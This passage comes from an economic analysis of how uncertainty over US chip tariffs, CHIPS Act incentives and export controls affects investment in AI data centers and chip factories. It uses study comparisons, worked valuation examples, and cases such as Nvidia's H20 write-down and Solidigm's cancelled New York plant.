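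Fleten and Ullrich treat the result as an association, not as proof of cause. The association was small over the full period and showed up mainly after 2016. Delays also have many causes besides rules, such as late equipment and slow grid connections.

The clearest case of uncertainty bringing investment forward is developers' rush to build wind farms before a tax credit was due to expire. They rushed partly because they expected the average credit to be lower later. But Chen calculated what would have happened if developers had known whether the credit would be renewed before deciding whether to build, with the same average chance of renewal. Fewer would have rushed, so part of the rush came from having to decide before they knew.

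### Effect sizes compared

The studies measure different things, so their effects can't be compared directly. The last column of the table marks which assets resemble a data center and which resemble a chip factory. A data center is large, fixed in place, dependent on a grid connection and built within a few years, while a chip factory is full of specialized equipment and takes longer to build. AI servers lose value faster than most of the assets in the table while their owner waits, so the same uncertainty probably reduces investment in data centers less than in power plants or factories.

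| Study | Investment studied | Measured effect of uncertainty | Separates spread from average? | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulen and Ion | Capital spending of US firms | 8.7% less when the index doubles | No | Mixed |
| Caldara and colleagues | Plants and equipment, mainly of US manufacturers | 2% less capital at worried firms; 1–2% less investment nationally | Partly | Chip factory |
| Handley and Limão | Chinese firms' entry into the US market | 38% more exports once the threat ended | Yes, with a model | Neither |
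| Kellogg | Texas oil wells | Less drilling, about as theory predicts | Yes, with market prices | Neither |
| Dolls and colleagues | Imaginary green projects at German manufacturers | Range of ±100% cancels a price rise from €50 to €175 | Yes, by random assignment | Chip factory, loosely |
| Fabrizio | Renewable power plants in US states | Growth 64% smaller in states that had repealed a reform | No | Data center |
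| Frankfurt School | Green spending of German firms | Green share of spending down 34% | No | Mixed |
| Chen | US wind farms | More than twice as many projects in 2011 | Partly, with a model | Data center |
| Fleten and Ullrich | Fossil-fuel plants in the PJM grid | Construction more likely to start | No | Data center |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | German power companies | Many invested anyway; no estimate of size | No | Data center |

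## Tariffs and subsidies for chips, servers and chip factories

None of those studies covers AI hardware. The US chip tariff comes closer to a direct test, because officials have threatened a broad tariff since 2025 but have so far imposed only a narrow one. President Trump repeatedly spoke of rates as high as 100% before and after the Commerce Department began investigating chip imports in April 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff*. That November, officials were privately saying they might not act soon, according to *Trump's semiconductor tariff plan likely delayed, officials say* (2025), a Reuters report in Virginia Business.

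On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a small group of advanced chips and products that contain them. He used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation in the Federal Register, defines the chips by two narrow bands of computing speed and memory bandwidth, which include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, concludes that the tariff applies mainly to chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

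Importers pay no tariff on these chips if they are for a US data center, which the proclamation defines as a site that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Chips for repairs, research, startups and several other uses are also exempt. White & Case notes that importers received no instructions on how to prove the use they claim.

Most of the equipment that the data center exemption is credited with shielding would have escaped the tariff anyway. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the exemption with letting $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, are too fast for either of the tariff's performance bands. The exemption matters mainly as a precedent for the second phase described in the proclamation, which would put "significant"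 tariffs on chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips.

### A review without a published result

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had until July 1 to report to the president on the market for data center chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The Commerce Department had published no report by August 27, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). The proclamation requires Lutnick only to inform the president, so an unpublished review may exist.

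That same day, Politico reported that the administration was considering a second round of tariffs that would cover laptops, game consoles and data center servers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reported that officials had privately indicated the January exemptions might not carry over. Lutnick reportedly favored letting each company import chips duty-free up to a limit based on the production it had committed to build in the United States. On September 2 he said publicly that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect to pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

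In late October the exemption remained in force and under review. A company ordering servers knew the tariff was zero for nearly everything it wanted, but not what it would be the next year or when it would find out. By Bernanke's reasoning, the lack of a date makes waiting less attractive than it would be before a scheduled vote.

For older Chinese chips, by contrast, the US trade representative has set the tariff's date, June 2027, but need not announce the rate until 30 days before, according to investingLive's *Washington delays semiconductor tariffs as it seeks China trade truce* (2025). Buyers who can postpone orders have a good reason to do so in early 2027, unless they expect a high rate, in which case it is better to stock up before the tariff starts.

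### Which server parts the November proposals would spare

The US can also impose tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices. On November 25, 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies had unreasonable policies on excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed tariffs of up to 15% on goods from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, 18% on Malaysia and Thailand, 20% on China and 35% on Vietnam, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Total duties on some Chinese goods would exceed 40% because other duties already apply to them, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026).

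The proposal for Taiwan would exempt most AI hardware, including complete servers, processing units, storage, network switches, processors and memory chips, according to a Taiwanese news report by 羅 (2026), *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*. Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers imported separately would be exempt only if they were for civil aircraft. A finished server rack from Taiwan would thus avoid the tariff, while a company that assembled the same rack in Texas would pay it on imported fans and power units. If such parts made up 5% of the cost of a $10 billion campus and faced a 15% tariff, the tariff would add about $75 million, or 0.75%.

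This removes only some of the uncertainty about Taiwanese servers. The list is a draft, open to comment until January 5, 2027, and products excluded from one tariff could still face the other. Mexican servers are a bigger source of uncertainty because the trade representative has made no finding on Mexico yet. Mexico sold the United States $80 billion of servers in 2025, nearly as much as Taiwan's $86 billion, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

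Tariffs on metals are comparatively settled. Steel, aluminum and copper products have carried duties of 50% since 2025. CSIS finds that these mainly raise the price of structural steel and cooling units, and that GPU boards and server racks have been exempt since April 2026. The duties raise the cost of a data center campus but give its owner little reason to delay building, apart from a January 2027 review of the exemption for refined copper.

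### Did buyers wait or rush?

A company that can import without a tariff today but may face a 25% tariff later has a reason to buy sooner, as the campus example showed. If companies are rushing to buy, imports should grow faster than the spending plans of the companies that use them, while a delay should show up as imports or plans falling behind.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server imports | $166 billion (Mexico and Taiwan) | $286 billion (first half, doubled) | 73% |
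| Capital spending of the four largest hyperscalers | $410 billion | $720–740 billion (October plans) | 76–80% |

The two grew at about the same rate, which suggests that purchases were largely unaffected. The comparison is rough because the import figures come from different sources, which may define servers differently, and the 2025 figure leaves out the smaller exporting countries. The hyperscalers' spending also probably rose during the year. If only 45% of it fell in the first half, imports were about $10 billion higher than the 2025 ratio implies, so there could have been a modest rush to import. Monthly import figures from around July 1 and after the August reports would allow a sharper test.

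There is little sign of delay, since the hyperscalers raised their combined plans during the year. Earlier, after Trump's broad "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Tariff Armageddon GPU Loopholes* predicted that rising interest rates and tighter credit would slow AI building in the short term. No such slowdown was visible, and Alphabet raised its budget over the rest of that year.

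CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, reports in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that the number of processing units arriving from Mexico fell by 24% in the year to August 2026 while their value more than doubled. CCIA argues that servers have become more expensive, not more numerous. Taken at face value, the figures also count against stockpiling, which would increase the number of machines imported. But a single modern AI rack can replace many ordinary servers, so computing power could have risen a lot even as the count fell.

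Buyers had two good reasons not to hoard servers. They could not get more because suppliers had sold their output months ahead, and a server loses value in a warehouse. If server rents fall by about a fifth a year, a server left idle for three months loses about 5% of its value, and the money tied up in it costs another 2.5%. Importing a server three months early and storing it pays if the chance of a 25% tariff in that time exceeds 30%. If trade deals would cap the tariff at 15%, the chance has to exceed 50%. A company that can switch the server on at once loses nothing by importing early, so the companies likely to do so are those with finished buildings and spare power.

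The glut of late 2026 could also have come from a rush to buy ahead of a tariff, since stockpiles become unsold servers when the tariff does not arrive. Weaker demand explains the glut at least as easily, and the returned chips and falling rents are evidence for it.

### The trade group's $900 billion

CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would put about $900 billion of planned US data center investment from 2027 to 2031 at risk. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay the tariff. CCIA wants the government to keep the tariff exemption for data centers and extend it to sites below 100 megawatts and to Section 301 tariffs. It also funded CSIS's brief, which reaches similar conclusions.

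The method appears in CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published in June. CCIA takes computing equipment to be 78% of data center spending and assumes that the United States imports 80% of it:

0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6%

The result is effectively a tax on every dollar of data center investment, assuming suppliers pass on the whole tariff. Both inputs are debatable. With Bernstein's figure of 58% for hardware's share of that investment, the tax would be 11.6%.

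CCIA then assumes how much planned spending three groups of builders would cancel, move abroad or put off until after the period ends.

| Builder | Share of planned spending | Share of it lost | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers and specialist AI companies | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other companies and smaller operators | 10% | 20% | 2% |
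| All | 100% | | 20% |

The June estimate of $450 billion was 20% of a $2.25 trillion buildout. The October estimate is twice as large because planned spending has grown, not because CCIA expects a harsher tariff. If the share is still 20%, planned spending is now about $4.5 trillion.

The shares in the third column are judgments, not measurements. CCIA argues that developers borrow heavily and expect returns of 11–19%, so the tariff would use up most of their margin. It cites the March 2026 cancellation of a 600-megawatt part of OpenAI's Stargate data center project in Abilene, Texas. But that project had financing trouble before any tariff applied to it. Some developers on CCIA's list, such as Vantage, mainly lease buildings to tenants who install their own servers, and those tenants, often hyperscalers, would pay the tariff. If developers gave up 20% of their projects instead of 40%, the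 total would fall from 20% to 14%.

An independent method, however, gives an effect of similar size. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (Long and Ostertag, 2026) assumes that businesses buy 1.15% less computing and communications equipment for each 1% rise in price. A 15.6% tax would then cut purchases by about 18%. The 1.15% figure describes ordinary businesses buying ordinary equipment, and hyperscalers short of capacity may respond much less.

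The larger problem is that CCIA modeled a 25% tariff on everything, while American trade deals with the EU, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland cap the rate on their chips at 15%. American Action Forum assumes that half of Taiwan's chips would enter free and the rest would pay 10%, an average of 5%. At that average, CCIA's formula gives a tax of 3.1%. CSIS finds that a tariff with an exemption for firms that invest in American manufacturing, which is roughly what Lutnick described in September, would probably add minimal cost to the buildout. CSIS's headline estimate of an extra $1.4 trillion under a 100% tariff also seems too high, because it counts every chip as imported. The same brief puts the imported share at 60%, which would give about $0.9 trillion.

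Some of the investment that CCIA counts as lost would also still happen. A campus that moves to Canada adds as much AI compute as one in Ohio, and CCIA counts a campus as entirely lost even if it slips only from December 2031 to January 2032.

Even if every input were right, the $900 billion would measure only the effect of a tariff itself, not the effect of uncertainty about it. CCIA's June paper does help show how wide that uncertainty is. It estimates a tax of 6.2% if the rate were 10%, 4.7% if servers were exempt and 1.9% with both changes. Adding the current exemption (zero) and the full tariff (15.6%) gives five possible taxes, which would average 5.7% if all were equally likely. The effect of uncertainty is the difference between investment when firms face those five possibilities and investment when they know the tax will be 5.7%.

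For data centers, that further effect is probably small. The $10 billion campus would cost $11.56 billion with a full tariff on its servers, so a campus worth more than that makes money either way and its owner will never regret building. Suppose instead that it is worth $11 billion, that the tariff has an even chance, and that the owner will buy the servers after the decision:

Build now: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.56 = $0.22 billion

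Wait a year: 0.5 × 1 / 1.10 = $0.45 billion

The owner waits in this case. But if a year's delay makes the campus worth just 5% less, waiting is worth only about $0.20 billion, so the owner builds. Falling rents alone would probably reduce a delayed campus's value by more than 5%. Tariff uncertainty should therefore delay only barely profitable campuses whose owners lose little by waiting.

### Tariff relief for companies that build factories

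The tariff that could raise a data center owner's costs is meant to help American chip factories. The proclamation promises lower tariffs to companies that invest in US production, and Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that companies committing to American manufacturing would be exempt. The framework deals with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan also offer lower tariffs in exchange for investment in US production, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*.

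Taiwan has the most detailed terms. Under its January 2026 agreement, a company building an American factory may import 2.5 times the factory's planned output tariff-free during construction, and 1.5 times its output once the factory is finished. The total it can sell in the United States tariff-free stays the same, because the finished factory supplies the difference. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach* describes relief scaled to both planned and completed capacity. A company that has already built gains as much as one that builds next year, so companies have no reason to delay construction to qualify for relief.

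Tariff relief is valuable only if the tariff takes effect. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion. It would be worth $24 billion if a broad tariff took effect and its owner were exempt, and $18 billion if the tariff never came. With even odds, building now gains $1 billion on average. Waiting a year and building only if the tariff takes effect gains 0.5 × $4 billion / 1.10 = $1.8 billion at a 10% discount rate, so the company waits. It may still announce the factory, buy land and apply for permits, because a pledge costs little and could earn tariff relief early. Pledges are a poor measure of investment under this policy. If the limit on relief counted only finished capacity, companies would announce fewer factories but, in this example, would not build more.

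CSIS cites an industry count of $630 billion pledged to 140 projects in 28 states, and a forecast that US chipmaking capacity will triple between 2024 and 2032. It also finds that a factory for older types of chip costs 10% more to build and 35% more to run in the United States than in Taiwan, even after subsidies. Settling tariff policy would not remove these higher costs.

### Grants that changed after signing

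The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered chipmakers grants and a tax credit. The government pays the grants in instalments as companies reach agreed milestones, so a new administration can reopen the terms of grants that are not yet fully paid. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that his department had renegotiated some awards he considered too generous.

The government went furthest with Intel. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion in unpaid awards into a stake of about 10% in the company, and gave up its right to reclaim $2.2 billion it had already paid. This made Intel more certain of its money, but the company had to issue shares in return. Other grant holders learned that the government could demand shares even after signing an award. That might matter because Fabrizio's study of power plants found that investment responded far less to new laws in states that had repealed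 an old one. It is hard to tell from what companies have done since whether the Intel deal had a similar effect.

| Project | What changed | Reason the owner gave |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | Enlarged from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025; later hurried by several quarters | Strong demand for AI chips from American customers |
| Intel, Ohio | First factory postponed in February 2025 from the late 2020s to 2030 or 2031 | Matching production to demand and limiting spending |
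| Samsung, Texas | Smaller plan and grant in late 2024; revived by a $16.5 billion Tesla contract in July 2025 | Customers |

All three owners attributed their decisions to demand. That fits the theory, because a factory without customers is worth little under any tariff. But their statements are weak evidence that policy played no role. TSMC announced its expansion at the White House while Trump was threatening chip tariffs, and a company that hopes for an exemption has little to gain by complaining that the rules are unclear.

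### The tax credit that ends in 2026

Companies do not have to negotiate for the tax credit. In July 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of eligible spending but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026. In June 2026 Long and Ostertag were still urging Congress to extend the credit through 2030. CSIS also warns that the forecast growth in American capacity depends on new legislation to extend such incentives.

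For a $20 billion factory with all its spending eligible, the credit is worth $7 billion, which is enough to make many unprofitable projects profitable and outweighs most of the differences between the possible tariffs. A company can secure the credit by starting physical work or by spending 5% of the cost, here $1 billion. If the company is sure to build and thinks there is an even chance that Congress will let the credit lapse, starting in December instead of January avoids an expected loss of $3.5 billion. If there is only a 30% chance that it will build, the expected loss is still about $1 billion. That is roughly what it costs to qualify, and part of that spending would be useful later.

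As with the solar projects, the number of factories that break ground just before the deadline won't reliably predict how many ever open. The rush to break ground should be smaller than it was for solar, though, because few companies can build chip factories and the supply of specialized construction workers is limited.

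## Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

The United States requires licences to export advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and has at various times required them for much of the rest of the world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licences. A refused licence blocks a server shipment, whereas a tariff adds to the server's price. A company that understands the licensing rule may still not know whether the bureau will approve its application, when it will decide or how long an approval will last.

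How quickly export sales are approved depends partly on what officials want. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to approve Nvidia's sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### A campus that needs a licence

Suppose a company wants to build a $10 billion campus in a country where the servers need an American licence. Under Bernstein's cost breakdown, the building and power equipment cost $4.2 billion and the servers $5.8 billion. Construction and licensing each take a year. The finished campus is worth $12 billion, but without servers, the building and power equipment would sell for half their cost, or $2.1 billion. The chance of approval is 80%.

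Start building now: (0.8 × (12 − 5.8) + 0.2 × 2.1) / 1.10 − 4.2 = $0.69 billion

Wait for the licence: 0.8 × ((12 − 5.8) / 1.10 − 4.2) / 1.10 = $1.04 billion

The company waits, and it would start early only if the chance of approval were above about 95%. The required chance is lower for a more valuable project. If the campus were worth $16 billion and lost 10% of that by opening a year late, a 56% chance would be enough.

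Suppose ten companies each apply for an export license for a new campus, and the bureau takes a year to refuse two and approve eight. The control itself stops the two refused campuses, because the bureau would have refused them even if it had decided on the first day. The other eight open a year late only because nobody knew whether they would be approved, and a faster bureau could prevent that delay without relaxing the control.

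### Five controls that changed course

Since January 2025 Washington has issued, dropped, suspended or rewritten each of the controls in this table at least once.

| Control | First change | Second change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (licences for chips worldwide) | Issued January 2025 | Enforcement dropped May 2025 | Mostly repealed; narrower rule in force since November 19 |
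| Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Licence required from April 2025 | Sales allowed from summer 2025 | Overtaken by the H200 |
| Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 | Licences for ten Chinese buyers | Still legal with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Tools for foreign-owned chip factories in China | Standing permission withdrawn in 2025 | Yearly licences with quantity limits | SK Hynix still negotiating for 2027 in November |
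| Affiliates Rule (subsidiaries of listed firms) | Issued September 2025 | One-year suspension from November 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Companies had to comply from May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. Two days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The bureau made the announcement by press release, so the rule stayed on the books. Pillsbury, another law firm, says companies had to decide whether to comply based on the risk.

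The bureau sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026, according to the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). It formally repealed most of the old rule that November, 18 months after promising to.

The bureau seems to have accidentally created doubt about an older licence requirement when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A 2023 rule had required licences for advanced chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into a different part of the regulations. Exporters asked whether the requirement still held (Holland & Knight, 2026). On May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that it did, wherever the subsidiary was located (Crowell & Moring, 2026). For a year, a data center owner in Malaysia with a Chinese parent could not be sure whether the 2023 rule applied to it.

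### The H20 write-down

Nvidia designed the H20 to be slow enough to sell in China under the rules of the time. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip there. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and it was unclear whether officials would grant any licences, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had already agreed to buy (Nvidia, 2025).

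Nvidia recovered part of its loss on H20 chips. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, had told investors that the company could not sell or repurpose the inventory (Fortune, 2025), which would have made the investment irreversible. A few months later, Nvidia reported that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

The US government let sales resume that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

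If Nvidia had expected the ban, it would still have lost the Chinese sales, but it would have ordered fewer chips and avoided the $4.5 billion write-down. The write-down is therefore a fair measure of what an unforeseen rule change can cost a seller. It is weak evidence about investment in data centers, since Nvidia's other customers were buying everything it could make.

### Licences from two governments

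In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review. Its conditions cap a seller's shipments to China and Macau at half of what it ships to American users. The seller must also show that the exports will not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

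Chinese buyers then also needed permission from Beijing, which wants companies to buy domestic chips. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that in July the list of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

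A chip sale that needs approval from two governments can be unlikely even if each approval is likely. If each government has a 70% chance of approving the sale and the two decide independently, the chance that both approve is 49%.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. About 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At an assumed $25,000 each, that quarter's sales would account for fewer than 100,000 of them, so it is unclear who owned the rest.

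Those chips are a real loss of AI compute while they stay in storage. If they are worth $15 billion and lose value as fast as other idle servers, three months in storage costs about $1.1 billion in depreciation and financing. Their owners probably can't sell them elsewhere without new American approval.

This loss is hard to attribute to uncertainty. Beijing fairly clearly prefers domestic chips, and a firm Chinese ban would also have kept the H200s out. But if both governments had announced firm positions in January, Nvidia would have had little reason to send several hundred thousand chips to Hong Kong.

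### A $45 billion factory and an unanswered application

The clearest case of a licence delaying a factory is SK Hynix's plant in Dalian, China, which makes NAND, the memory used for storage in phones and data centers. The Korean memory maker agreed in 2020 to buy the plant from Intel for $9 billion. It took over shortly before the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to advanced Chinese factories. The United States at first exempted foreign-owned plants, but in 2025 the Commerce Department replaced the exemptions, which also covered Samsung and TSMC, with yearly licences.

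A chipmaking tool needs parts and service for as long as it runs, so a one-year licence covers only a small part of the investment. In November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating over the equipment needed to keep its Dalian plant running in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

SK Hynix also wanted new tools to fill empty space at Dalian. The income would help its American subsidiary, Solidigm, pay for two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, costing about $45 billion. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August and repeatedly redrafted the application. Kessler told them that the government did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade factories, but the department never formally refused. The Treasury, which also had to grant a waiver, was waiting to see what Commerce did.

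Reuters reported on December 4, 2026 that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan (carried by The Korea Times as *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, 2026). The licence had still not come. A slowdown in the NAND market also contributed. Prices had fallen across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027.

The delay in the licence decision became more costly for Solidigm because the 35% tax credit for chip factories was about to end. If all $45 billion had qualified, the credit would have been worth about $15.8 billion, so a licence granted in January would have been worth far less to the company than one granted in December. Solidigm could have started physical work without the licence to secure the credit, but it would have begun building without the Dalian income meant to help fund the factory.

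At most part of the $45 billion should be counted as a loss to uncertainty. Commerce had said in August 2025 that it did not intend to license upgrades, and Kessler's answer in the meetings was close to a refusal. A company that is only waiting for news tends to keep cheap options open, but Solidigm gave up its option to lease the site, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). Solidigm therefore seems more likely to have expected a bad outcome. The county executive, Anthony Picente, said Solidigm couldn't get what it needed to commit to this site "or to any site, at this time".

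Solidigm may still build elsewhere, but the months of negotiation probably delayed it. A quick refusal in September would have left it four months to find other funding before the tax credit expired.

### Data centers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Overseas campuses most closely match the example of the company waiting for its servers. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters had reported that the Emirates might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That November, the Commerce Department announced the first large licences for local companies, allowing G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 current chips each. G42's licence came six months after the campus was announced and covered at most about 7% of the Emirates' reported annual allowance. Some of the delay came from bargaining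 over security and Gulf investment in the United States, which would have taken time under any licensing system.

In Southeast Asia, by contrast, builders faced few country-wide limits after the Diffusion Rule lapsed, until the bureau published a new rule with immediate effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states.

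Its other main part concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A data center anywhere in the world needs a licence if it provides them with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. By Nvidia's published specifications, that is only about 760 H200s. Sites that share work over a network count as one data center.

A company cannot avoid this rule by importing early, as it could with a tariff, because the limit applies when an owner starts serving Chinese customers on chips it already has. Data centers that were serving Chinese customers before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule applies to past as well as future investment (see the earlier table), so the threat of such a rule should have made builders wait.

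It also affects the H200s that Beijing would not let into the mainland. A Chinese company with 100,000 of them in a Malaysian data center would have about 130 times the limit. Chinese policy keeps the chips out of China, and American policy restricts the company's use of them abroad unless its existing American licence covers that use.

The rule is only partly final, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may change the threshold. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Exporters trying to predict the next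 revision now have to consider several agencies.

American hyperscalers gain from these exemptions. A Malaysian developer that waits a year for a license may lose its customers to Microsoft or Google, which can import chips there subject to reporting requirements. In that case, licensing delays the local developer's campus much more than it delays the growth of Malaysia's total computing capacity.

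### Chips that went to other buyers

A blocked sale reduces the world's AI compute only if nobody else buys the chip or the chipmaker produces less as a result. Nvidia's accounts suggest that other buyers took the chips for most of this period. China's share of its sales fell from about 10% in early 2025, counting only the H20, to about 2% in the quarter ending in October 2026, counting only licensed H200-generation chips. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier.

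These figures can't show what Nvidia would have sold without the controls. But its suppliers were short of capacity in early 2026, and customers outside China had booked months ahead, so selling more chips to China would have meant selling fewer to others. The bureau's condition on factory capacity rests on the same assumption. The controls therefore changed who got the chips but had little effect on how many were made.

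This argument has become weaker. If rents are falling and some servers are unsold, as in late November, the chips from a lost Chinese order may no longer find another buyer, and Nvidia would order fewer chips from its manufacturers. Location also matters, because a chip barred from a Gulf campus with available power may go to an American campus that waits years for a grid connection. The number of chips would be the same, but fewer would be running.

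Diversion is harder when export controls block a factory. A tool that can't go to Dalian can go to a plant in Korea, but Solidigm's empty space in Dalian remains unused, and a replacement factory takes years to build.

### Stockpiling and Chinese substitutes

A Chinese chipmaker that fears losing access to foreign tools has a reason to buy them early. Most tools last for years and are easy to store, so hoarding them costs less than hoarding servers. Holding a $50 million machine idle for a year costs about $5 million in financing at 10%. If the factory would lose $25 million without it, buying it a year early pays once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 20%.

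Sales figures from SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, are consistent with a rush to buy before export controls tightened. Chipmakers in China bought $28.3 billion of equipment in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. Their share of the world total rose from 26% to 42% while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were tightening their rules. The purchases also include ordinary expansion, which Chinese subsidies encourage, and the figures do not separate this from stockpiling. A large fall in later purchases would be better evidence of stockpiling.

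Foreign owners have done something similar. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 even as future access to Western tools became less predictable. Rising NAND prices gave them an ordinary commercial reason to upgrade. They were also testing Chinese tools in case Washington tightened its limits on exports and maintenance. Those tools cost 20–30% less than Western ones, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026).

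Chinese AI companies face a choice like the one in Bernanke's cartel example. They can build on Nvidia's chips, which offer the highest return if access lasts, or on domestic chips, which offer a moderate return either way. But they are short of computing power and lose a lot by waiting, so many have bought whatever chips they could get instead of pausing. Each reversal in American policy makes domestic chips look safer, and Beijing's import limits also push companies toward them. Over several years, this shift could add to the world's chipmaking capacity, although a firm and permanent American ban would encourage the same investment.

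### Can the evidence separate uncertainty from the ban?

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the best-known study measuring how export controls affect companies. It covers American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under the controls. These suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in stock market value, and their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell. They did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

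Most of that is the effect of the ban, since a supplier barred from selling to a customer loses the income however certain the rule is. But the suppliers also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that the controls did not target, which suggests some effect of uncertainty. They may have feared that the next list would include those customers. They may also have decided that checking every Chinese customer costs more than the sales are worth, which would be an effect of the controls themselves rather than of uncertainty. The study measures suppliers' losses, so it can't show how much less AI compute anyone built.

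The Affiliates Rule might allow a cleaner test. It extends the restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own by half or more. The government published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November for one year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On the day the suspension was due to end, the government extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China also extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American entities by two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

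During the suspension the affected subsidiaries can buy as before, so any fall in their orders must come from what they and their suppliers expect. A two-month extension does little for a buyer whose tool takes longer than that to build and deliver. If uncertainty matters, orders for equipment with long delivery times should have weakened as each end date approached, while orders for parts that ship within days should have held up or risen as buyers stocked up. Comparing the two would not remove the rule's expected effect, but since both kinds of order face the same rule, the difference between them would show how much the timing matters.

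## Local bans and electricity rules for data centers

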